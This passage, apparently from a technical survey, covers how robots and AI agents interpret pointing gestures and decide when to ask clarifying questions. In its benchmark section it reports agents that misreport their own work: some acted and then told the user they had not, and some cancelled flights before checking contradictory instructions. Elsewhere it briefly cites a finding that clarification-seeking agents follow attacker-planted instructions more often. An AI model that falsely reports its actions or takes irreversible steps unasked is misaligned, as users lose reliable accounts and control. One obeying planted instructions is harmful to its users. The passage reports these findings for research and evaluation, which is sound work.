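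A gesture also tends to make one candidate likelier than the rest, and asking "this one?" can then yield more information than asking about colour. Suppose two of four cups are red, and the robot gives one red cup a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%. The answer to the colour question has an 80% chance of being "red", so asking it yields only 0.72 bits. Pointing at the most likely cup and asking "this one?" yields 0.88 bits. When answers are reliable, the best yes-or-no question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict.

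The same calculation works for the other parts of a reading. In the earlier example with two cups, the robot was 70% sure which cup the user meant, 80% sure that "away" meant the sink, and 90% sure that the saucer should stay. Settling these points would yield 0.88, 0.72 and 0.47 bits of information respectively, so the robot should ask about the cup. If a glance from the user had raised its confidence in the cup to 95%, the robot would learn more by asking about the sink.

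However, information gain doesn't measure how much a wrong choice would matter. If a worker points at a tray and wants any one of four identical bolts, asking which one yields up to 2 bits but doesn't improve the result. An agent should therefore choose the question that most improves the expected result of acting, and use information gain as a quick substitute when it can't estimate its losses.

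### Why an easier question can be better

People don't always answer correctly. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), pairs of people played a cooperative version of the board game Battleship, and their answers to questions about the board were right 92.5% of the time.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, show that information gain already takes this into account. It is equal to

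robot's uncertainty about the answer − user's average uncertainty in giving it

A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the user can give with confidence. One study looked at robots that learn how a person wants them to move. If the preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, a robot that only tried to halve the range might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would halve the range, but only if the person could tell the two speeds apart. One popular method for choosing questions gave its highest score to a choice between two identical movements. In simulations, robots that maximised information gain learned faster than robots using that method. People also found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

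For the four cups, suppose users answer "this one?" wrongly 1% of the time, because they only have to look where the robot is pointing. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 0.82 bits, of which 0.08 comes from user error, so the question yields 0.74 bits. If users erred on the colour question as often as the Battleship players did, it would yield 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 bits. "This one?" is the better question if the error rate for the colour question exceeds about 4.5%. Few people would confuse red with white that often, but they might confuse cream with beige, or get the cup's material wrong.

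Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example for the time it takes to answer. The robot stops asking when the penalty exceeds the information gain for every remaining question.

### Open questions and named differences

Questions about a target differ in how much the agent could learn from the answer and in how they tend to fail. The table uses the same four cups and assumes accurate answers.

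| Form | Example | Possible gain | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Which one?" | 0 to 2 bits | The user doesn't know what the agent needs |
| Named difference | "A red one or a white one?" | 1 bit | The user may see or describe the difference differently |
| One indicated candidate | "This one?" | 0.81 bits | It may take several turns |
| All candidates labelled | "Number 1, 2, 3 or 4?" | 2 bits | The agent needs a way to show the labels |

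An open question can work well when the agent has little idea what the user means. *GuessingGame* (2025) found that open-ended questions yielded more information than yes-or-no questions in a text guessing game. But the player answering those questions knows that the guesser has only words to go on. A user who has just pointed at a cup may think the target is obvious and not know which detail to add.

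Users may also answer by pointing again. In *Just Like This*, the system for creating animated objects, 77% of replies to clarifying questions included something other than speech when users could point, and 93% did when they could also demonstrate movements. An agent that listened only for words would miss part of most of these replies. An agent waiting for an answer must also check that it comes from its user, since *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents seeking clarification were much more likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

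When the agent's question names a difference between the candidates, the user can tell what the agent needs to know. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) presents a system that asks such questions about requests like "bring me a book". Gemini 3 Pro lists the colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations of each candidate. The system then calculates the information gain of asking about each attribute and picks the attribute with the highest gain. With one red cup, one white cup and two blue cups, asking about colour yields 1.5 bits.

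If two attributes tie, the system uses the one that people find easier to remember. The researchers determined this by having 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's features. Text came first for books, drinks and snacks, colour for cups and bins, and shape for stuffed animals. Material and size ranked low for nearly everything, so asking about "the larger one" may be a poor choice even when size would divide the candidates well.

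The researchers then compared the system's questions with two kinds that Gemini wrote more freely. For one set of books, the system asked, "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" With no restrictions, Gemini mentioned that there were several books, named one and asked which to bring. When told to choose a single attribute to ask about, it asked, "Which color book would you like?" After people answered, Gemini identified the right object 88.5% of the time with the system's question, 79.4% with the unrestricted one and 73.7% with the one about an attribute it chose. People also rated the system's questions the easiest to answer.

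The test used only scenes in which one well-chosen question could settle the target, and it left out objects that Gemini had failed to detect. It also didn't include a version that used information gain without ranking attributes, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped. The system treats all candidates as equally likely because its users don't point. An agent that has seen a gesture should instead use its actual belief about how likely each candidate is, which may make a different question best.

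It probably makes sense to calculate the gain outside the language model, as this system does. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models choose poor questions in games of twenty questions. Turning a chosen attribute into a sentence is much easier for them.

A robot can also describe a single candidate and ask the user to confirm it. *INVIGORATE* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier system that fetches objects from cluttered piles, asks questions such as "Do you mean the cup on top?" It describes objects by their position relative to other things, because clutter often hides their shape or colour. The robot uses a POMDP to decide whether to ask or grasp, with a penalty of 2 for a question and 10 for fetching the wrong object. If the user says "no, the left one", the robot adds "the left one" to the original description.

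In 100 spoken requests across ten scenes, INVIGORATE fetched the right object 83% of the time, compared with 68% for a system that always followed its best guess. It asked an average of 0.65 questions per request. Without questions, its success rate was about 17% lower, mostly because it grasped the wrong object. An experimenter answered the questions, so mistaken answers were probably rarer than they would be at home.

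In one of its failures, a user asked for the "remote" and meant a black one at the back, which other objects partly covered. The robot gave the black remote such a low probability that it took a white one without asking, so being able to ask a good question didn't help.

Position is often the only difference between identical objects, but "the left or the right?" is ambiguous if the user and robot face each other across a table, because the user's left is the robot's right. Asking "the one nearer to you?" or pointing avoids this.

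### Pointing at a candidate or highlighting it

Rosen and colleagues compared ways for a robot to ask "this one?" Their robot, PVD-POMDP (Physio-Virtual Deixis POMDP), extends FETCH-POMDP, the question-asking robot from the previous section, by adding the user's gaze and more ways to indicate an object. Eighty people took part, each in one of three conditions. In one, the robot asked no questions and waited until it was sure enough to choose. In another, it asked by pointing or looking at an object. In the third, it asked by placing a virtual sphere over the object in the user's mixed-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room.

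Participants stood two metres from a table that held three identical red markers, two identical glasses and a rubber duck. Each made 18 requests using speech, pointing and gaze. If the robot hadn't chosen within 30 seconds, the researchers counted the request as a failure.

| How the robot asked | Accuracy | Average time | Trust (0 to 7) | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 72% | 7.6 s | 4.45 | 29.9 |
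| Pointing or looking | 82% | 8.1 s | 4.90 | 24.1 |
| Highlighting in the headset | 93% | 5.1 s | 5.40 | 19.0 |

The two groups whose robot asked questions had significantly higher accuracy and trust and a significantly lower workload than the group whose robot didn't. Highlighting was significantly faster and more accurate than pointing or looking. It also had better average scores for trust and workload, but those differences could be due to chance.

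Pointing is clear but slow, because the robot has to move its arm. Looking is quicker, but people have trouble telling which of two neighbouring objects a robot is looking at. The planner therefore tends to choose looking when the objects are far apart and pointing when they are close together. Highlighting is both quick and clear. A quicker question also raises the ask threshold, so a robot that can highlight will tend to ask more readily, which may account for part of its higher accuracy.

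Highlighting also made accuracy more consistent between participants. The standard deviation was 20 percentage points without questions, 17 with physical gestures and 7 with highlighting. Some people's requests seem to have been much harder for the robot to interpret, and clear questions presumably helped those people most.

All three groups wore the headset because it tracked their gaze, so its novelty or discomfort can't explain the difference. But the study compared highlighting with moving a robot's body, and highlighting doesn't require a headset.

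*A Comparison of Visualisation Methods for Disambiguating Verbal Requests in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sibirtseva, Karaoguz and colleagues, 2018) tested three ways to highlight the objects a user might mean: on a monitor beside the table, on the table through a projector, or in a headset. In the study, 29 people asked a robot for Lego blocks by colour and shape, while a hidden operator interpreted their words. The system highlighted every block that fitted the description so far, and the user added details until only one was left. If the remaining blocks looked the same, numbers appeared next to them.

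The three methods took about the same time. People made mistakes, such as describing or picking up the wrong block, in about 1% of turns with the projector, 2% with the monitor and 4% with the headset. They found the headset the most engaging, but 25 of the 29 preferred the projector. The researchers blame the headset's narrow field of view, which sometimes made people lose sight of part of the table. Headsets have improved since 2018, but a projector or an ordinary screen may still be enough for a fixed workspace.

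Showing all the candidates at once can save several rounds of asking "this one?" It also lets the user see whether the right object is missing from the robot's list. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026) suggests that robots do this in augmented reality, with text labels where they help. On a computer screen it takes almost no effort, since an agent can number the elements that "this" might refer to and let the user press a key to choose.

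People sometimes choose the wrong object even when the right one is circled. In *Mixed Reality Deictic Gesture for Multi-Modal Robot Communication*, Williams, Bussing and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of a robot behind 18 blocks and click on the block it referred to. The robot either described the block (for example, "Look at that red cube"), circled it in the viewer's picture and said "Look at that", or circled it and described it. People chose correctly 60.5% of the time with the description alone, 92% with the circle and 92.5% with both.

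The description did so badly because half of the targets were identical to another object, so the words fit both. The remaining 8% of errors with a circle are more surprising. They may come from careless clicking by online participants, but they suggest that Rosen and colleagues were optimistic to assume that people always understand a highlight and then answer correctly 99.9% of the time.

People rated the robot highest for both effectiveness and likability when it used the circle and the description together. They rated it as more effective with a circle alone than with a description alone, but they didn't like it any better. A robot that highlights a cup should probably still say "the red cup?" The words can also help the user notice a mistake if the highlight is slightly out of place.

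### One question after "bring me that"

Oyama and colleagues' robot system, MIEL, uses regions of space to interpret Japanese demonstratives and can also ask a question. They tested it in a room laid out like a home, where it had mapped 114 objects. Their 90 instructions came in three versions, from a full description to a bare demonstrative. The robot gave the five most likely objects to GPT-4o, which either picked one or wrote a clarifying question. The researchers allowed only one question because more would take time and burden the user. For comparison, a person stood where the robot had been and did the same task.

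| Instruction | Robot, no question | Robot, one question | Person, no question | Person, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |

The question helped most when the instruction was least specific. For "bring me that", it reduced the robot's failures by about a quarter, from 26 to 19 out of 30 cases, and the person's by four-fifths, from 10 to 2.

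Oyama and colleagues attribute the gap to the robot ignoring the speaker's gaze and to GPT-4o's trouble writing useful questions. GPT-4o repeatedly asked, "What is the object used for?" If the candidates are four cups, the answer is "drinking" whichever one the user means, so the question yields 0 bits. It might separate a cup from a book, but "the cup or the book?" would do so more directly and would also show the user which objects the robot was considering.

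The shortlist may matter even more than the question. Before asking anything, the robot had the right object among its top five in only 47% of the "bring me that" cases, while the person had it in 97%. So more than half the time, GPT-4o's five options were all wrong when it had to choose one or write a question. The robot's low score may be partly because it drew its pointing line from the eye to the wrist, the least accurate of the five methods He and colleagues compared.

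When the shortlist may be wrong, a question that offers only the objects on it can lead the user to pick the closest match instead of the object they meant. The robot should leave room for another answer, as in "the cup, the book or something else?" If the user says "something else", the robot can ask them to point again or describe the object.

### How people ask each other

People often don't ask about an ambiguous "that". In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 text conversations in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. The builder could see the blocks but not the plan. The researchers marked phrases that could refer to more than one thing, and found that builders almost never asked what such a phrase meant. The builders guessed, placed the blocks, and then often asked something like "like that?"

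In one conversation, the instruction referred to "the previous one", which could mean two things. The builder guessed wrong, was told "not the one you just placed", and fixed it. A language model given the same conversation asked which of the two the speaker meant. In another conversation, the builder misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" and had to redo a lot of work.

Many of the ambiguous phrases didn't need a clarifying question. When someone says "that's perfect", it rarely matters exactly which blocks "that" includes. A misplaced block is also easy to remove, so acting first and then checking was often sensible. Acting first suits an agent only when its action is as easy to undo.

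The language models asked about ambiguous references more often than the builders did. The best model, Llama 3.3, asked a relevant question about five of the 16 phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the virtual world, while the builders asked about none. But the researchers told the models that they must ask if anything might be unclear, and the builders had no such rule, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often models would ask by default. The models were also fairly old and mostly small.

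Builders asked questions when the instruction left out a detail, such as "what color blocks?" or "how should they be oriented". They also asked questions that made later instructions unnecessary, such as "both sides or just this one?" An agent could ask the same kind of question when it has to decide whether "make this green" applies to one "Buy" button or all of them.

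## Training an agent to know when it is unsure

The ask threshold is only useful if the agent's confidence is roughly right, and a newly trained model is often overconfident. A designer can address this overconfidence in five steps. Researchers have tried the first two and part of the fourth with gestures, but the evidence for the rest comes mostly from images, text and screen clicks.

| Step | Main evidence |
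|---|---|
| 1. Record gestures with known targets | Pointing datasets |
| 2. Have several people interpret each gesture | Psychology experiments on pointing |
| 3. Train on the spread of their answers as well as the right answer | Image classification |
| 4. Calibrate on gestures kept out of training | Images, text and clicks, plus some work on pointing errors |
| 5. Train the choice between acting and asking | Instructions in words |

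### Recording gestures and disagreement

The designer first records people pointing, circling and selecting, and finds out what each person meant. For example, the volunteers for EgoPoint-Bench named the target aloud, and those in YouRefIt tapped it. The recordings should cover the distances and clutter the agent will meet, along with idle hand movements and targets that its detector misses. It is safer to calibrate and test the agent on people whose gestures it did not train on. Otherwise the agent may learn a few people's pointing habits and look more accurate than it will be with a new user.

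Next, several people watch each recording and choose the target without knowing which object the user meant. The more they disagree, the less clear the gesture was. Suppose six of ten observers choose the left cup and four choose the right, but the user meant the right. Training only on the user's intended target pushes the model's confidence in the right cup towards 100%, even though most observers chose the left.

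The designer can instead train the model towards a mixture:

desired probability of candidate i = (1 − λ) · t_i + λ · q_i

Here t_i is 1 for the true target and 0 for everything else, q_i is the share of observers who chose candidate i, and λ is the weight given to the observers' choices. With λ = 0.5, the desired probability of the right cup is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If users who make this gesture mean the left cup 60% of the time, the desired probabilities for the left cup still average 60%, but they vary half as much between recordings as t_i does. The model should therefore need fewer recordings to learn how ambiguous the gesture is.

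A large λ can also make the model worse by teaching it the observers' habit of guessing too high. To check for this, the designer can look at gestures where about 60% of observers agreed. If their choice was the target in far fewer than 60% of those cases, λ should be small.

This mixture is an inference from work on images. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training on individual annotators' probabilities gave better calibration than training on one combined label per picture. Gestures are probably ambiguous enough for this to matter. *That and There* (2019), a study of how people judge a robot arm's pointing, found that many of the gestures were ambiguous and that a uniform pointing cone didn't fit the results.

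### One number for all confidences

The trained model may still be overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all of the model's raw scores by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score for candidate i, and the sum covers all candidates. A T above 1 softens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them, but neither changes the ranking. The designer picks the T that gives the true targets the highest average log probability on the calibration gestures. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this method to be the simplest and fastest of those it compared, and often the most effective.

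A robot might report 95% confidence in the left of two cups but be right only 70% of the time. Confidence of 95% means the two cups' scores differ by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Dividing that difference by T = 3.5 reduces it to 0.84, which corresponds to 70% confidence. The same T lowers 60% confidence to 53%. In He and colleagues' fusion rule, giving a single channel a weight of 0.5 has the same effect on that channel as a T of 2.

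T should be fitted to what users meant, not to the observers' majority vote. Tao and colleagues show why with artificial data in which one group of cases had one label 70% of the time and another 30%. A majority vote always gave these cases the first label, so fitting to the majority labels gave T = 0.62 and made the model more confident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against labels drawn at the true rates.

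They found the same bias with real annotators. For one image classifier, fitting T to majority votes gave 2.03, while fitting it to the full spread of answers gave 3.18. With two candidates, the first value would reduce a raw confidence of 99% to 91%, and the second would reduce it to 81%. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found that majority labels gave too low a T in all nine model-dataset combinations tested. The resulting error was much larger for judgments about sentences, where people disagree more, than for pictures of objects.

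Designers can fit T without dozens of observers. Tao and colleagues got equally good results from one randomly chosen annotation per example. A recorded gesture comes with an even better label, the target its user meant.

One T may not suit every gesture. If a robot is overconfident only about objects across a room, a single T will leave it overconfident there and make it too hesitant close up. With pointing, the designer can also correct the measured direction. The robot in *Context Aware Robot Navigation using Interactively Built Semantic Maps* (2017) subtracts the average error found in earlier recorded gestures, then measures how far each object is from the corrected direction, in units of the typical spread of those errors. It treats the gesture as ambiguous if the ratio between the two smallest distances is too close to 1.

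A probability for each cup is a better basis for deciding whether to ask than the ratio of their distances, which can mislead. With a spread of 10°, cups at 5° and 15° have a distance ratio of one to three, and the nearer one gets a probability of 0.73. Cups at 0.5° and 1.5° have the same ratio, but the nearer one gets only 0.50.

### A set that contains the target

Conformal prediction gives the agent a set of candidates that contains the target at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated. For each of N calibration gestures, the designer calculates

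score = 1 − probability the agent gave the true target

and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. If ε is the acceptable rate of missing the target, the cutoff q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For a new gesture, the set contains every candidate with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 19 calibration gestures and ε = 0.1, the cutoff is the 18th score. Suppose that score is 0.75. The set then contains every candidate with a probability of at least 25%. If the robot gives the two cups 73% and 27%, both are in the set, so the robot should ask. If it gives them 80% and 20%, only the left cup is in the set, so the robot can act.

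The set can also be empty, for instance when five cups have a probability of 20% each. An empty set indicates great uncertainty, so a robot that asked only when the set held two or more candidates would need a separate rule for it. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies the method to decisions by groups of AI models, such cases go to a person for full review.

Nineteen calibration gestures are too few for real use. The 90% rate is an average over all possible calibration sets, and with 19 gestures there is about an 8% chance that the true rate for the designer's own set is below 80%. A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 gestures. With fewer, the agent's candidate set has to include every option.

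### KnowNo and what its guarantee requires

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used this method in KnowNo, an early system for deciding when a robot should ask. A language model wrote up to four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and the system added "an option not listed here". The model then gave each option a probability. If the conformal set held more than one option, the robot asked a person to choose.

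In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. The target success rate was 75%, and the robot achieved 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their combined probability passed a fixed threshold, needed help at 72% of steps to plan equally well. Labelling 400 calibration examples took about four hours, so the method takes fairly little time to set up.

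KnowNo's guarantee holds only if people answer the robot's questions correctly, the language model has an accurate description of the objects present, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. New instructions must also resemble the calibration examples. A robot calibrated on adults in a tidy office may fall short of its guaranteed success rate with children in a playroom.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) drew a circle around each click an agent predicted, sized to contain the centre of the target at a chosen rate. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark, circles meant to contain the centre 95% of the time did so 92.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that the examples used to set the circle sizes differed from the test examples, and they recommend checking the rate again for each new model or interface.

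A circle can meet the promised rate and still be too large to be useful. For the four models with downloadable weights, circles needed a radius of 833 to 1,547 pixels to reach a 90% rate on the same benchmark. A circle that large can cover much of the screen.

The guarantee is also only an average. If three-quarters of gestures are close up and the set contains the target in 99% of those, it can miss 37% of the targets across the room and still reach 90% overall. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) addresses a similar problem in image search by calculating a separate cutoff for each type of query. A designer could do the same for near and far gestures. Even then, the 90% rate isn't guaranteed for sets with one candidate, where the robot acts without asking. If half of its instructions produce such sets and all the missed targets fall in that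 half, the robot will be wrong on 20% of the instructions it acts on without asking.

The calibration examples also need the right labels. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) shows that a prediction set calibrated on majority votes is only guaranteed to contain the majority's label. This is another reason to record what the user meant by each gesture.

Finally, KnowNo's rule doesn't account for the stakes. In the two-cup example, the robot asks when its confidence is 75% or less. That is close to the 73% threshold for an ordinary wrong cup, but much too low when the wrong cup would go in the bin, where the threshold was about 95%. The designer would have to choose a smaller ε for risky actions.

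Later systems tried to fill some of these gaps. *LBAP* (2024) added a check on whether the robot could carry out each step, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) used conformal prediction when fine-tuning the planner. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot predicts the results of several possible movements before choosing one. If its prediction set contains only "none of the above", it asks a person to correct its movements, because a question about the target wouldn't help.

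Yuan and colleagues also found that overconfident models ask too many questions under conformal prediction. If a model is confidently wrong on some calibration examples, it gives the right option a tiny probability. The cutoff then has to be low enough to include such unlikely options, so nearly every set contains several. The team reduced the problem by having the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each possibility, and then judge the robot's options under each one. Telling the model to reason step by step was no substitute, and in some tests it led to questions almost every time.

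### Learning what a question is worth

An agent with calibrated probabilities can apply the ask threshold using scores that a designer sets by hand, as FETCH-POMDP did. Training the agent to choose when to ask becomes more useful when there are many possible questions, or when it is hard to predict how well the agent will use the answers. The three recent systems below all learned from instructions in words.

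Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, value a question by what it adds to the result:

value of a question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

To estimate the value of a question, the training method starts two simulated runs from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. In one, the agent asks the question. In the other, it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something later. The difference in results trains both the agent and a small controller, which predicts the value of each possible question. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

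In the earlier example with two cups, asking scored 4 points and taking the right-hand cup averaged 1, so asking scored 3 points more on average. Paired runs would give the same average difference, because asking scores 6 points less when the user wants the right-hand cup and 16.5 more when they don't.

With Qwen3-4B, a small model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On a travel-planning task it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for a model trained on demonstrations and 42.3% for one trained by reinforcement learning on final results alone. In two settings it led the next-best method by less than one point, a difference that could easily be due to chance with three training runs each.

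Asking questions becomes more useful as an agent gets better at using the answers, and less useful as it gets better at working alone. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

Choosing which questions to explore by information gain did worse than CLEAT's method in all six settings tested, and worse than no guidance in two of them. The CLEAT paper's example of an informative but useless question is asking which airline the user prefers when both available flights are on the same airline.

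CLEAT includes a penalty for asking a question only where the benchmark specifies one. Otherwise, the controller will ask whenever it predicts any improvement, however small. A designer who cares about interruptions should subtract a penalty for them from the result before training.

The method could suit gestures well. It needs many runs from the same starting point with the same goal, which is hard to arrange with a live user. A recorded gesture with a known target can be replayed as often as needed, but the designer still has to simulate the user's answers.

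### Guessing and needless questions

Rewarding only success should in theory teach an agent to ask, because a good answer makes success more likely. But the agent can learn this only if it tries asking during training and uses the answers well. If it starts out by guessing, it may never discover that asking would have helped. A plain success reward also treats a harmful mistake like any other failure, so the agent gets the same reward for deleting the wrong file as for doing nothing.

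Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested this kind of training on questions about financial documents, such as one asking for an amount without saying which year. After initial training on example conversations, their model never asked for clarification. After further training that rewarded only correct answers, it asked for clarification on just 8.7% of the ambiguous questions.

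Their system, CIGAsk, adds two rewards. One measures whether the user's reply brings a frozen copy of the model closer to the truth:

information reward = 0.3 × [log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)]

For a gesture, the correct answer would be the recorded target. If the target were a cup and the reply "the empty one" raised the frozen model's probability for it from 0.60 to 0.95, the reward would be about 0.14. If the robot instead asked what the object was for and the user said "drinking", the probability would not change and the reward would be zero.

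The other reward depends on whether the original question was labeled ambiguous. If it was, the model gains 0.3 for asking for clarification and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. If the question was clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing extra for answering directly. The table shows what each reward contributed. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the words of the final answer match the correct one.

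| Training reward | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With reward for asking | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The full system gave the best answers, but it asked for clarification on about a quarter of the clear questions. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so over 1,000 questions the system would make about 140 useful requests and 218 needless ones.

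The size of the rewards may be partly responsible. Asking earns 0.6 more than not asking when the question is ambiguous, but only 0.3 less when it is clear. Considering this reward alone, the model does best by asking whenever it thinks the chance of ambiguity is above one in three. A designer could raise that threshold by increasing the penalty for needless questions.

The choice of model also matters. Trained with the same rewards, Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones, so an agent can learn to ask without asking many needless questions.

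Freezing the copy that judges the replies was important. When Li and colleagues used the current version of the model instead, so the judge changed during training, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions.

To use a reward like this for gestures, a designer would need labels showing which gestures are ambiguous. The designer could label a gesture ambiguous when observers disagree about what it refers to, except in cases like the four identical bolts, where any choice would do.

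### Teaching a robot to ask and act

In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to ask clarifying questions and carry out the clarified instruction. A large language model wrote 1,150 short dialogues based on pictures of the robot's workspace. Each dialogue contained an unclear instruction, one to three questions with answers, and a clear final instruction. The researchers used these dialogues to train a small multimodal model when to ask, when to act, and when to refuse because the target was missing. They then froze that model and trained a separate component to move the arm, using 410 human demonstrations.

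The robot succeeded in 93% of the pick-and-place trials when the first model stayed frozen while the arm learned to move. When the first model kept training during that stage, it completely lost its ability to clarify instructions, and the robot failed every trial.

Lin and colleagues' robot succeeded in 82.7% of trials, across 11 tasks with 20 trials each, when given unclear instructions such as "put the fruit on the plate" with several fruits in view. π0, a robot-control model, succeeded in 79.1% when given the clear instruction from the start. On the unclear instructions, π0 combined with a planner 36 times as large as Lin and colleagues' succeeded in 78.2%. Their robot therefore succeeded in eight and ten more trials out of 220 than the other two systems, so all three may be about equally good.

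These trials don't show how often the robot would ask needlessly, because all the instructions it had to clarify were ambiguous. To extend the method to gestures, the designer would need to add pointing hands to the training pictures, including many clear gestures that call for no question.

### Users who answer too well

CLEAT and CIGAsk both learned from simulated users. CIGAsk used GPT-4o, which was given the user's intended meaning and told to answer only the detail asked about. Real people mishear questions, answer a different one or say "that one" again. An agent trained on near-perfect answers will tend to overestimate how much a question will help and trust the reply too much.

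A simulator that answers badly can teach the agent that asking is pointless. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulator with two smaller models. In a check of eight cases, the larger model's replies fitted the user's intention every time, while the smaller model's did so only once. The agent trained with the larger model did almost as well as before, but the one trained with the smaller model asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions. Random errors in a simulator's answers are therefore a poor way to imitate real users.

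For gestures, it would be better to record how people respond to a robot's questions than to use a simulator that replies only in text. Users in *Just Like This* often answered by pointing, which such a simulator would leave out. The designer can replay the recorded replies during training, including the vague and mistaken ones, in their original proportions.

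## Testing whether an agent resolves gestures well

A useful test includes both clear and ambiguous gestures, which should differ as little as possible in other ways. Otherwise an agent can score well by never asking for clarification (if all the gestures are clear) or by always asking (if all are ambiguous). *CLUE* (2026) points out that every example in InViG, a dataset of conversations about objects in pictures, contains at least one round of dialogue. A model trained on InViG will ask even when the instruction is clear.

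### Pairs of scenes

Testers can use pairs of scenes, one clear and one ambiguous. Suppose a user points at a cup two metres away. In the clear scene, the only other cup is a metre to one side, about 27° from the first as seen by the user. In the ambiguous scene, the other cup is 10 cm to the side, or about 3°. The user, the words, the gesture and the camera stay the same.

The easiest way to keep the gesture the same is to film it once and edit in the second cup. But people may point more carefully when objects are close together, as Herbort and Krause's participants walked closer to a crowded map. The tester should therefore film some of the ambiguous scenes with both cups present and check that the agent does about as well on them as on the edited ones.

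*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks to test agents that carry out written instructions in simulated software. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. In the other, one detail of the request, the environment or the tools is different, and the agent should refuse or ask because acting would be wrong. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25%.

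Across 263 pairs and 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They averaged about 39% on ambiguous actions, the category closest to an unclear gesture. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 33.3% there, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee that an agent handles ambiguity well. That category has only about 30 pairs, so small differences between models are unreliable.

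Newer models won't necessarily be better at holding back. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later versions got better at acting and worse at holding back, while Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back. Designers should rerun the test whenever they change the model behind an agent.

In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user it hadn't. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A gesture test should therefore record the order of events, and if an agent deletes something before asking about it, the test should count that as a wrong act. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent did no harm but stopped without refusing or asking, which would leave a user wondering what had happened.

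### A panel to set the standard

Testers can easily misjudge how ambiguous a scene is. In *EgoUseBench*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave agents first-person video of a user's surroundings and asked them to do related tasks on simulated websites, such as finding a product the user was looking at. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing. When the video arrived during the task, GPT-6.1 Terra asked a question in only one but succeeded in 23. If each request had fitted two things equally well, guessing would have succeeded in about 14. Some scenes probably favoured the intended answer.

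To avoid this, the tester can have 20 people watch each scene from the agent's camera and choose the target. The scene counts as clear if at least 18 agree and ambiguous if no more than 14 do. The tester can report scenes where 15 to 17 agree separately. A smaller panel is more likely to misclassify a scene. If a quarter of people would choose a different cup, at least 9 of 10 panel members will still agree about 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for at least 18 of 20.

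An agent's choice should be scored against the target the user meant, with the panel's answers used only to measure how ambiguous the scene is. Observers who follow the line of the arm may nearly all choose the same wrong object, which makes a misleading gesture look clear. An agent that uses the line from the user's eye to the fingertip may do better than the panel in these cases.

Once they know the consequences of a mistake, panel members should also say whether they would act, show the target before acting, or ask. *AQuA* (2026), a dataset of ambiguous questions about pictures, uses four levels of ambiguity because asking isn't always the best response. When context makes the meaning of "this" obvious, the model should answer. When a few meanings are plausible, it can answer for each. It should ask only when there are too many possibilities, as with "What shape is this furniture?" in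 a room full of sofas and tables.

### Who answers the agent

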